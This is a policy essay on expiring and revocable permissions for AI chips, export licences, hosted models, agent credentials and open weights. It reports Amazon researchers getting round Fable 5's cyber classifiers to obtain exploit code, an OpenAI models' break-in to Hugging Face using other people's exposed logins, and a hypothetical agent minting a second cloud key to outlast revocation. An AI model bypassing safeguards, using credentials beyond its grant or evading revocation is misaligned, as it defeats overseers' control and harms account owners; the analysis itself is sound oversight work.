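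A mistake in the manufacturer's own firmware is more worrying, because it affects every chip with that version. The manufacturer can release a corrected version and raise the minimum version number, but the chip's owner has to install it, and an owner who is exploiting the mistake won't. Adding offline licensing to chips already in use also depends on owners being willing to install an update. Petrie suggests making the update a condition of the warranty or of favourable treatment in future export applications, but neither incentive would persuade a smuggler.

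No chip maker appears to sell AI chips with offline licensing yet. O'Gara and colleagues listed tamper resistance, privacy, cost and the time needed for large-scale development as open problems. NVIDIA has since deployed software that checks where its chips are, but it publicly opposes any built-in control that could turn them off.

### Comparison with a remote off switch

A chip with a remote off switch works until it receives a signed command to stop, so it relies on revocation. The table compares it with a chip that needs an offline licence.

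| What goes wrong | Remote off switch | Offline licence |
|---|---|---|
| The connection fails | The chip never gets the command and keeps running | The chip runs until its licences are used up, unless new ones arrive another way |
| Somebody steals the signing key | The thief can shut chips down | The thief can keep chips running |
| The issuer disappears | Nobody can stop any chip | Every chip in use eventually stops |
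| A hostile state controls the issuer | It can shut chips down at once | It can refuse new licences, and chips stop as the old ones run out |

The owner of a chip with a remote off switch can block the shutdown command by disconnecting the chip from the network, much as the thief in the café blocked the browser's query. Disconnecting doesn't help if the chip runs on an offline licence, because the licence expires anyway.

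Offline licensing does worse than an off switch if the signing key is stolen. The chip accepts forged licences as genuine, and because the regulator's public key is part of the firmware, replacing it means updating every chip. Honest owners will install the update, but an owner with a supply of forged licences has a strong reason not to. The regulator is then relying on a revocation that the holder can ignore. A thief with the key to an off switch can do more immediate damage by shutting down other people's data centres, but the victims will want the update as soon as they can get it.

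### A week without signatures

Even a temporary outage at the issuer can cause trouble. If 100,000 chips run continuously on 30-day licences with evenly spread end dates, the issuer has to sign about 3,333 licences a day, or a little over two a minute. In Petrie's design, a chip also loses the rest of its current licence when it powers down. If each chip restarts at random about once a month, the number rises to roughly 5,300 a day.

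No official could consider that many licences one by one. A regulator would instead approve companies or data centres, and its computers could then easily sign licences for every chip on the approved list. Petrie would let the chip makers' servers deliver the licences but not approve them, since a manufacturer might be reluctant to refuse its own customers. As with an agent's automatically refreshed tokens, a short licence term does little unless an official also has to reapprove the list from time to time.

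Suppose the signing system fails for a week. If the chips have no spare licences, 3,333 stop each day, the first within half a minute. By the end of the week 23,333 chips, or 23%, are idle, and their owners have lost about 82,000 chip-days of work, nearly 12% of the week's total. If every chip has a spare seven-day licence, none of them stops. A two-week outage would stop 47% of the chips without spare licences and 23% with them.

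The reserve also gives an extra week to holders whose permission the regulator has deliberately withdrawn. After the regulator stops signing, the chips run for another 15 days on average without a reserve and 22 with one, and the last chip stops after 37 days instead of 30. That delay seems acceptable because the reserve keeps chips running through a week-long failure. Operators would probably ask for a reserve of several months, which would defeat the purpose of a 30-day term.

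A large training run divides its work among thousands of chips that must stay synchronized, so losing a few can halt the run until engineers restart it without them. If all 100,000 chips were in one cluster with evenly spread end dates and no reserve, an outage would interrupt the run almost at once. If they all had the same end date, there would be a 23% chance that the date fell within the week of the outage and every chip stopped. Otherwise the outage would do no harm. A regulator should therefore spread end dates across holders, as with model licences, but let the chips in one cluster expire together.

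### Objections from NVIDIA and China

A foreign buyer has to worry about deliberate outages. In the summer of 2025, China's cyber regulator summoned NVIDIA over its H20 chips. The regulator alleged that US experts had revealed that NVIDIA's chips could report their location and be shut down remotely, as quoted in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025).

NVIDIA replied with a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) attributes to the company's chief security officer, David Reber Jr. The post denies that the chips have kill switches and argues that they never should. It mainly argues that a built-in control creates a single point of failure, which hackers and hostile states would try to exploit. It cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip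 that the US government introduced in 1993 with a backdoor for its own use. Researchers found fundamental flaws in the chip, and users lost confidence. The post also compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake.

NVIDIA's post criticizes controls that disable a chip "without user knowledge and consent". Offline licensing is different, since the buyer would know about it and nobody would send the chip a command. But the signing key and the issuer are still single points of failure, and having consented is little reassurance to a buyer that accepted licensing because it couldn't get the chips any other way. Offline licensing mainly gives that buyer time, because the chips keep working until their licences run out.

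NVIDIA also points out that its processors are used in CT scanners and air-traffic radar, where a mistaken shutdown could be deadly. A licensing rule could exempt such equipment. O'Gara and colleagues note that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced, as of 2023. But exempting scanners wouldn't protect a hospital that also relies on a model running in a licensed data centre, so the reserve would still matter.

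The company has a commercial interest in denying that its chips have an off switch, since Chinese customers may stop buying if they suspect one. But Petrie argues that licensing might let chip makers sell to buyers whom export controls now exclude. O'Gara and colleagues think governments would need extremely high confidence before lifting existing controls, and that a more realistic benefit is to avoid extending the controls to countries through which smugglers might send chips.

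### Sharing control of the key

To remove the single point of failure, Petrie proposes requiring several regulators, or some fraction of them such as two-thirds, to sign each licence. For example, the United States, the importing country and a third country could each have a key, and the chip could accept any licence with two of the three signatures. A thief with one key could not forge a licence. If one regulator disappeared, the others could keep the chips running, and a single hostile government could not shut down a data centre. If each regulator were unavailable 5% of the time, independently of the others, fewer than two would be available only 0.7% of the time.

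The same arrangement makes withdrawal harder. If American testers found that a model was dangerous, the US could not stop the chips running it as long as the other two countries kept signing. Requiring all three signatures would let any one country stop the chips, but the failure of any one issuer would also eventually stop every chip. No number of required signatures can both let a single government stop a chip and protect the chip's owner from that government. The countries would have to choose between these two aims before the chips were sold.

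The importing country also has to believe that the chip has no second, hidden switch. An open design would help, since the importer's own engineers could study it. Petrie wants auditors and security researchers who are independent of the chip makers to test the system, and wants rewards for anyone who finds a flaw and reports it privately. But the importer would still need to check that the finished chips match the published design, which is hard without taking some apart.

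### Chip bills and location checks

US lawmakers have concentrated on finding out where chips are. *Tracking AI Chips*, by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes large-scale smuggling as undermining export controls. According to Mollman (2026), *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed smugglers were getting computers with its chips into China.

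The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a security mechanism on exported AI chips. Under the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), the mechanism must allow "reliable verification" of whether a chip has been illegally diverted. That clause does not require a diverted chip to stop working. The department could choose periodic inspections, statements from the company or signals from the chip. Rehman objects that an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move the evidence first, and that a year is too long to wait.

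The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But NVIDIA's representatives had privately told Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, that the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster said the representatives put nothing in writing. His account is more believable now that NVIDIA has begun tracking chips itself. Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) reports that NVIDIA announced on 30 November that "neoclouds", newer companies that rent out AI computing, must use its Fleet Intelligence software if they are outside the US. NVIDIA is also appointing a compliance chief who will report to Huang and the board, according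 to Stanciuc's *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (2026).

Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips and estimates their location partly from communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within ten milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the computer that sent the query. A slow answer proves much less, because a busy network also causes delays. A smuggled chip may not answer at all, so whoever runs the check must decide how to treat missing replies, as browser makers had to do with certificate revocation checks.

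Offline licensing would let the regulator stop issuing licences to any chip that had not recently proved its location. The chip would then stop working even if nobody ever found it. Software can check the location, so no official would have to defend each refusal. Honest owners with network faults would need enough licensed time in reserve to fix them.

The location requirement may soon become law. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee has backed a set of chip bills that members want to add to the annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he was the last person whose approval was needed. One of the bills would also ban sales to China of chips in the class of NVIDIA's powerful Blackwell line for at least 18 months. If Congress had to renew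 the ban to keep it in force, the end date would favour NVIDIA, just as the end date in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would favour developers.

### Annual approvals for Samsung and SK Hynix

US export licences already have end dates, usually after four years, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can revoke them early. But they control only deliveries, so a chip that has reached the buyer keeps working after the licence ends. Ending an export permission therefore most affects holders that need further deliveries, such as chip factories.

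The South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix make memory chips in China with American equipment. After the US restricted exports of this equipment in 2022, both obtained "validated end-user" status, which let them keep importing it with no end date. Samsung's plants in Xi'an make 35% of the world's NAND flash, the memory used in phones and solid-state drives, according to Asia News Network's *South Korea’s Samsung, SK hynix brace for fallout*.

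By early September 2025, BIS had formally rescinded the two companies' status, effective 31 December. Fortune (2025) reported that it also withdrew the status of TSMC, the Taiwanese chip maker. BIS had never published TSMC's status, so it had no public rule to amend, but the effect was the same. The administration said it was closing loopholes that put American companies at a disadvantage, but The Diplomat (2025) pointed out that no American semiconductor company still had a chip factory in China. The administration's stated reason did not depend on the holders having broken any condition, so good conduct would not have protected them.

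BIS planned to let the factories keep operating but not expand or upgrade. It estimated that the change could bring more than 1,000 extra licence applications a year. The Commerce Department therefore proposed a "site license", according to the market research firm TrendForce. Each company would list the types and quantities of equipment it needed for the year, for the government to review. Reviewing a few lists takes much less work than reviewing a thousand applications, which makes a one-year term practical.

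The US approved Samsung's and SK Hynix's shipments of chipmaking tools to China for 2026, according to unnamed sources cited in The Standard's *US approves Samsung SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026*. The companies will have to apply again every year, SiliconANGLE's *Samsung, SK Hynix receive US approval to ship American chipmaking gear* (2025) reported on 30 December, the day before their old status ended.

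Deliveries now stop at the end of each year unless BIS approves more, whereas until the end of 2025 they could continue unless BIS revoked the companies' published status. Revoking that status gave the companies about four months to prepare. An industry source told Asia News Network that new equipment takes months to stabilise and that uncertain approvals complicate production planning. If approvals keep arriving in the last days of December, the companies will hardly be able to plan.

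If the US refused a renewal, the installed machines would still work, but the factory would lose access to new equipment and gradually fall behind. Refusal is therefore less drastic than switching off a data centre's chips, which makes it easier for an official to carry out, but it takes effect much more slowly. The annual deadline also gives the US something to withhold in unrelated negotiations with South Korea. The approvals for 2026 end on 31 December, when the new system reaches its first renewal.

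## Withdrawing AI models and agents already in use

In June 2026 the US government made a developer switch off two AI models that the public was already using, then allowed them back into use less than three weeks later. This is the most direct test of revocation on a large commercial model.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, went only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. Anthropic made Fable 5 available to everyone, so it added classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests if they look like part of a cyberattack. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company said that Anthropic had told the government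 about the launch several times beforehand and that the government had not objected.

### From a warning to a shutdown

On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing power, called government officials. Its researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite the classifiers and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

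Accounts of Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and offered no details. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and users had lost access by about 10 p.m. Revocation took less than five hours from the order, and about a day from Amazon's warning.

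Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's order required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that the requirement applied "until further notice" and that he threatened criminal and civil penalties. US citizens could lawfully have kept using the models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut everybody off, including its own foreign staff. A regulator can withdraw a model from some users and not others only if the developer already has the information needed to tell them apart when the emergency begins.

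The order also reversed the default, so that by Friday night Fable 5 would stay off if the government did nothing, whereas on Thursday it would have stayed available.

DigiCert's customers had a day's warning and used it to plead for more time, but Anthropic's customers had no warning and could complain only after the models were withdrawn. Al Carns, a British MP, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5 (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute lost access while it was still evaluating the models. CEPA, a Washington think tank, argues that the order, which was meant to stop cyberattacks, hurt the people who defend against them.

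### The return

On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives asked Lutnick what it would take to lift the order and who would decide. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5* (2026), also asked whether unrestricted models could do the same things, and requested an answer by 26 June.

That day Lutnick allowed a list of organisations to use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. The list included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Fable 5 remained unavailable. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress", and he kept the right to change the list at any time. *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*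 (Axios, 2026) reported that it was still unclear how Anthropic had dealt with the original concerns.

Lutnick lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that, in exchange, Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (techpartner.news) reports that Commerce can bring back the licence requirement if circumstances change or if Anthropic breaks its commitments. The public knows these terms mainly from journalists who saw the letters and from Anthropic's account. Nobody has published the protocols or said what would count as a breach.

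### An untested legal power

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it now needs a licence to export something. Commerce has often sent such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never one this broad, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The letter takes effect at once, with no public consultation. It also didn't get the interdepartmental review that ordinary licence applications get. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress in July that the law required no such review.

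Lutnick relied on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One lets Commerce put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Officials feared those services would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

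Critics mainly object that nothing was exported. A foreign user of Fable 5 sends a question over the internet and gets an answer, while the model's weights stay on the servers that run it. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS treated remote use of software as outside its export rules, and Mayer Brown notes that the opinions are still on the BIS website. In January the House passed a bill to extend the rules to remote access, which would probably have been unnecessary if the rules already covered it.

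Commerce could reply that access can amount to a transfer, because a rival can ask a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing. Export rules already distinguish between source code, which programmers write, and object code, which computers run. Engineers can partly reconstruct source code from object code, with a lot of work, but showing object code to a foreigner in the United States does not count as an export. It would be odd to treat a model's answers more strictly.

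In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) is more sympathetic to the government and calls its authority plausible. The rules cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which can include tools for cyberattacks, so they might cover some of a model's answers. But this would justify blocking only those answers. To block all foreign use, Commerce would also have to show that Anthropic's safeguards couldn't separate dangerous answers from harmless ones, which the two sides disagreed about.

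The provision on military intelligence also names particular countries, whereas Lutnick's order applied to Canadians as well as Russians. One customer, a Californian company called Legion LegalTech that makes software for lawyers, sued because its developers in Canada could no longer use Fable 5. It filed its complaint on 23 June and asked the court to strike down the order. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the company claimed a contractual right to the model. It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from the law firm that represented it.

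Alegeus got a court to delay DigiCert within about an hour, but Legion waited 11 days to sue. The government lifted the order a week later, so no judge ruled on whether it was lawful. A revocation this short can end before a court examines it, even if it was illegal. The next developer to receive such a letter may fight it, and it is unclear who would win.

### Why the government acted

David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that a trusted partner of both the administration and Anthropic had found a serious flaw, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused the administration's request to fix it or withdraw the model. In his account, the order was a reluctant last resort. Unnamed sources told the news outlet Semafor that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used Amazon's method. Nolan notes that the evidence for this was unclear, and Anthropic said the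 White House had never mentioned it.

Anthropic argued that the flaw was trivial. It later tested other models and reported that several less capable ones could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read Amazon's report, also thought the government had overreacted. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions network defenders normally ask. Anthropic had given her the report, so she was not wholly independent.

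Others suspected that the June order was revenge. In February and March the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. A commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* doubted that the model had seriously frightened officials and saw the order as part of the same feud. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, publicly celebrated the order. Sacks denied that it was connected to the feud.

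Courts have disagreed about the Pentagon's measures. A judge in the US District Court for the Northern District of California called the record behind them "slim" in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A divided appeals court in Washington sided with the Pentagon, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*. Neither ruling establishes why the Commerce Department acted in June.

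The timing fits the security explanation fairly well, since the order came a day after Amazon's warning and not at a turning point in the Pentagon dispute. But the bad relationship may explain why a phone call about a modest flaw led to a worldwide shutdown. Officials said they did not plan to restrict other models because none had reached the level of Mythos. For that to explain why they singled out Anthropic, the flaw must have given people access to abilities at that level, which Anthropic denies. Kessler told Congress that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". Publishing that evaluation would have settled much of the argument.

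### Was the reversal a failure?

Reversing a revocation is appropriate if the holder has fixed the danger. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's method in over 99% of cases, and said that government testers had examined the old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong. So the government restored the model after the developer had changed it, rather than simply giving in to angry customers.

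It is much less clear that the change made anyone safer. If weaker models could already do what Fable 5 did for Amazon, blocking it in Fable 5 protected very little. The new classifier also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic's other promises mostly concern future models and its relations with the government, not the flaw that Amazon reported. A regulator that restores a permission in return for general cooperation can't show that the danger has gone, and it may teach developers that goodwill matters more than test results.

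The order stopped the models within a day. If the flaw was serious, this contained it until Anthropic had a fix, but if it was minor, the government wrongly shut down a good product for about 18 days. Outsiders can't tell how serious the flaw was, because the government has not published the danger it found, the test it applied or the result. Certificate authorities have to explain late revocations on a public bug tracker. A regulator could likewise publish its reasons for revoking an AI model, leaving out details that an attacker could use.

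Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, blames the lack of smaller remedies. Commerce might, for instance, have ordered Anthropic to send every cybersecurity request to an older model until it had retrained the classifier. This was probably feasible, because Anthropic already uses its older Opus 4.8 for requests that Fable 5's classifiers block. Hospitals and law firms could then have kept using the newer model for other requests. But any such rule depends on software recognising cybersecurity requests, and Amazon had just shown that this software made mistakes.

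The Center for American Progress wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts. Maldonado, in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, also wants Congress to clarify the authority to shut down AI models. If a restriction had an end date, Commerce would have to justify extending it, whereas under Lutnick's open-ended order, Anthropic had to persuade Commerce to lift the restriction.

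The case is weak evidence of how a developer determined to resist would act. Anthropic ignored the informal demand but obeyed the legal order within hours, although it publicly disagreed. Bove points out that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public and had good reason to avoid open hostility with the government. Anthropic also carried out the shutdown itself. A developer abroad, or one with less to lose, might have kept its servers running while its lawyers contested the order.

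### Retirement dates set by developers

Developers also withdraw models for their own reasons, usually because an old model takes up chips that a newer one could use. Most now publish the retirement dates. OpenAI lists when it will shut down models that other companies' software uses, and suggests a replacement for each. By 2025 Anthropic was promising business customers at least 60 days' notice, and Amazon's cloud service Bedrock was promising at least six months. Microsoft lets cloud customers choose whether their software switches to a newer version of the model on the retirement date or stops working.

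Many of these dates are the earliest a model might be retired, not a default expiry. For a model still in normal use, Anthropic usually says that retirement will come "not sooner than" a certain date, which tells customers how long they can count on the model. If Anthropic makes no decision, the model stays available after that date. The model expires by default only once the company has announced a firm shutdown date, and even then the company can postpone it.

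OpenAI has withdrawn GPT-4o, a popular model, from the public first without notice and later with notice. On 7 August 2025 it launched GPT-5 and removed the older GPT-4o from its chatbot, ChatGPT, the same day. Many users had got used to GPT-4o's warmer manner, and some had come to treat it as a friend. They protested loudly, and OpenAI promised within about a day to bring the model back for paying subscribers. It did so within a week, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said users would get plenty of notice before any future retirement.

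At the end of January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Users protested again and organised petitions, but this time OpenAI kept to its date. Two weeks was arguably not a lot of notice, but it was enough for people to save their conversations and try something else.

Much else had changed in those six months, so the date can't be given all the credit. By OpenAI's count, only 0.1% of users were still choosing GPT-4o on a given day, and the company had adjusted its newer models to suit people who missed the old one. For a service with hundreds of millions of users, 0.1% is still hundreds of thousands of people, so the protest was not tiny. Announcing the date in advance also gave the protest's organisers something to campaign against. The notice probably helped OpenAI more than it calmed users, because the company expected the reaction and had a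 plan ready.

OpenAI was giving up an old product that cost money to run, and it earned revenue from the replacement, so neither withdrawal shows how a developer would behave if it wanted to keep the model. A regulator ending the licence of a company's best model would face both angry users and the company's lawyers. The August reversal is more useful as a warning, because only about a day of complaints undid a decision that the company had made in its own interest.

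### Credentials for agents

An AI agent can lose its access while its model keeps running. A common kind of access token contains its expiry time and the issuer's signature, so a tool's server can check it without contacting anyone. This is fast, but as with web certificates, a revoked token still looks valid until it expires. If tokens last an hour, a stolen one is useful for an hour at most. A long-lived key works until somebody deletes it.

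Short-lived permissions interrupt long tasks. Suppose an agent with a one-hour token is moving 500 customer records from one database to another, deleting each original after copying it. If the token expires after record 300, the server refuses the next request, leaving the company's records split between the two databases. If it expires after a record is copied but before the original is deleted, that record exists in both. Programmers can prevent most of the damage by having the agent record its progress and by making each step safe to repeat. They can also have the agent check that enough time remains on the token before it starts a step that it mustn't leave half done.

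Most systems avoid the interruption by renewing access with a refresh token, which keeps some of the benefit of a short term. If an administrator cancels the refresh token, the agent can't get new access tokens and loses access within an hour, even if the tool's server is never notified.

In January 2025, the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many internet standards, issued security guidance that covers stolen refresh tokens. One method it recommends is to replace the refresh token after each use. If a thief and the real software both hold a copy, one of them will eventually use a token that has already been replaced, and the server can then cancel the whole series. The 2025 versions of the Model Context Protocol also require a tool's server to accept only tokens issued for that server, so a thief can't use a token from one tool on another.

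The same guidance recommends that a refresh token expire after going unused for some time. This works for an app that someone installs and forgets about, but it doesn't limit an agent that works all night, because each request for a new token restarts the inactivity period. An agent also needs a fixed limit, such as eight hours from when a person approved the task, regardless of activity.

The short life of an access token gives little protection if a thief also has the refresh token. In August 2025, thieves stole both kinds of token from Drift, an AI chat agent sold by the company Salesloft. Drift used the tokens to reach its customers' accounts at Salesforce, which stores companies' sales records. From about 8 August the thieves copied data belonging to hundreds of companies. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's tokens for Salesforce on 20 August, about 12 days after the copying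 began. The cancellation was straightforward because Salesforce both issued the tokens and ran the servers that accepted them.

An agent can also extend its own access by creating new credentials. Some agents manage a company's cloud account and have the right to create keys for other programs. Suppose such an agent creates a second key on Sunday to finish a job, and the security team deletes the original on Monday. The agent can keep working with the second key, even if nobody intended it to. To withdraw access fully, the issuer therefore has to keep a record of every credential made with the original and cancel those too.

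The safest design prevents the agent from renewing its own access. A separate program can hold the refresh token, give the agent one short-lived access token at a time, and stop when the approved period ends. The agent must not be able to read that program's files or change its settings. A person then has to approve any further period, which is tolerable if each approval covers a whole task rather than an hour of it. If requests arrive every few minutes, people will approve them without reading them.

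None of this helps when an agent uses credentials that nobody gave it. In an incident disclosed in 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. On the way, they used exposed logins to enter at least four other services, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026). The logins belonged to other people, so cancelling every credential OpenAI had issued to the models would not have blocked their access to those accounts. Exposed logins were one part of a larger attack and may not have been decisive. Still, if the owners had used credentials that expired within hours, any that had been exposed for longer than that would have been useless.

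### Downloadable weights

Expiry and revocation both work only if somebody refuses to run a model without permission. If a developer publishes the weights, anyone with suitable computers can save a copy and run it without asking, so an order to the developer no longer stops the model.

A developer may not even have the legal right to withdraw permission. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025 under the Apache licence, which is perpetual and irrevocable for anyone who keeps to its terms. Meta's Llama licence lets the company end a user's permission if they break its terms, and the user must then delete the model. But Meta has no list of everyone with a copy and no way to check that they have deleted it.

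A government could still make it illegal to use a published model, either from a set date or by a later order. Large companies would stop using it, cloud providers would refuse to host it, and the best-known download sites would remove the files. The largest models need expensive servers, so many users would have no practical way to run them without a cloud provider. But the people most likely to misuse a model are the least likely to obey the ban. Cloud providers also can't easily recognise a banned model, because changing just one of its billions of weights gives it a different cryptographic fingerprint.

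The June order would not have worked on a model whose weights had been published. Anthropic's tests included Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, which has released other K2 models for download. Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5 and wrote the same exploit code. If that ability was dangerous enough to justify a shutdown, Commerce had removed it from one American service while a Chinese model still had it.

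The shutdown also made downloadable models more attractive. Lawfare reports that the Japanese AI company Sakana advertised a model as free of the risk of export controls, and that the US defence contractor Palantir urged its customers around the world to use open-weight models so that they could "control their fate". Both companies had a commercial interest in this argument, but it would have convinced a customer that had just lost a service overnight. Every revocation of a hosted model gives other customers a reason to move to one that nobody can revoke, so a regulator that revokes often or without explanation will be able to withdraw fewer of the models in use.

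In *OML* (2024), Zerui Cheng and colleagues proposed that developers release a model's weights in a form that anyone can download but that works properly only with the owner's authorisation. If the authorisation had to be renewed every month, every copy would expire by default, wherever it was. They considered scrambling the model's code, encrypting the computation and running it inside a protected part of a chip. They first built something more modest, a model trained to give secret answers to secret questions so that its owner can recognise an unauthorised copy. This helps the owner detect misuse but doesn't stop the copy from running.

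Preventing use is harder because the computer normally needs the unencrypted weights to run the model. If they are in ordinary memory, the machine's owner can save them and run the model without ever needing another key. Some chips have protected hardware that can keep the weights from the owner, but researchers have repeatedly found ways into such hardware. Keeping the weights encrypted throughout the computation would avoid exposing them, but it is far too slow for a large model.

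A lock on weights also has to withstand every attacker who downloads the model. Tampering with a licensed chip unlocks only that chip, but if someone extracts the weights of a locked model and posts them online, anyone can then download a copy that never expires. The lock also removes much of the reason for publishing weights, since outside researchers can't freely study or adapt a model they can't read.

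The decision to publish a model's weights is therefore the last one that an issuer can be sure of enforcing. A sensible rule would let a developer offer the model through its own servers first, where the government can still order a shutdown, and publish the weights only after outsiders have had several months to look for faults. Fable 5 had been public for two days when Amazon reported its flaw. If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, the order of 12 June would have affected the model on the company's own servers but not the copies others had downloaded.

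## Combining expiry and revocation in one AI permit

As long as a model runs only on servers, one permit can both expire on a set date and be revocable before then. Published proposals for AI licensing tend to leave out either expiry or revocation.

### Terms in existing proposals

*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, from the campaign group ControlAI, proposes three US licences. A developer would need one to train a model with more than 10^25 calculations, a cloud company would need one to run a very large data centre, and anyone building a product on a licensed model would need one for that product. None of the licences has an expiry date, and ControlAI's British version has no renewal clause either. A board could order a dangerous model to be shut down, so each licence would last until the board acted. The US version would automatically approve some product licences that were "substantially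 similar" to existing ones. If a product licensed earlier turned out to have a fault, the regulator would have to find every licence it had granted on the basis of that product's approval.

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would have federal examiners check the safety practices of the largest developers. The whole scheme would end after nine years "unless Congress reauthorizes it". As with the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, a developer that disliked the examinations would gain if Congress did nothing. ARI proposes a stricter default for disagreements about whether a safeguard is adequate, which is that development or deployment should stop until the matter is settled.

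The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill that LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists as pending in a House committee, goes into far more detail. A large company may not "develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" without a current disclosure statement, which it must renew every year, but the bill creates no licence for releasing a model. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts but nothing about safety, and officials could not reject it on the grounds that a model was dangerous. A company that let its statement lapse would owe $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year. The rule covers only companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years, so some might pay the penalty instead of renewing.

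The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed auditor to report on their safety at least every six months. An auditor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model. The bill counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. The March finding in the invented case might qualify, since an attack on a water utility could poison that many people, and the Secretary could act before one happened. But Sexton (2026) points out in *Check Before Launch* that the bill never requires anyone to judge whether a model should be released to the public.

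### Suspensions that expire

When a suspension has an end date, the permission comes back if nobody acts. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could suspend a model at once on a preliminary determination of danger, but this provisional order would lapse after 45 days. The developer would have 10 days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary would then have 30 days to hold it and rule, and would have to show that "adequate evidence supports the order". Any final order that followed would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after a new finding based on the facts at that time.

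Other proposals set different limits, and the AI Kill Switch Act, the other July bill in the House, sets none.

| Proposal | When an emergency order lapses | What keeps it in force |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Never | Nothing further |
| FRONTIER Act | After 45 days, then every 90 | A written finding, and a new one for each renewal |
| ARI | After 72 hours | A request to a court, which must rule within a fixed period |
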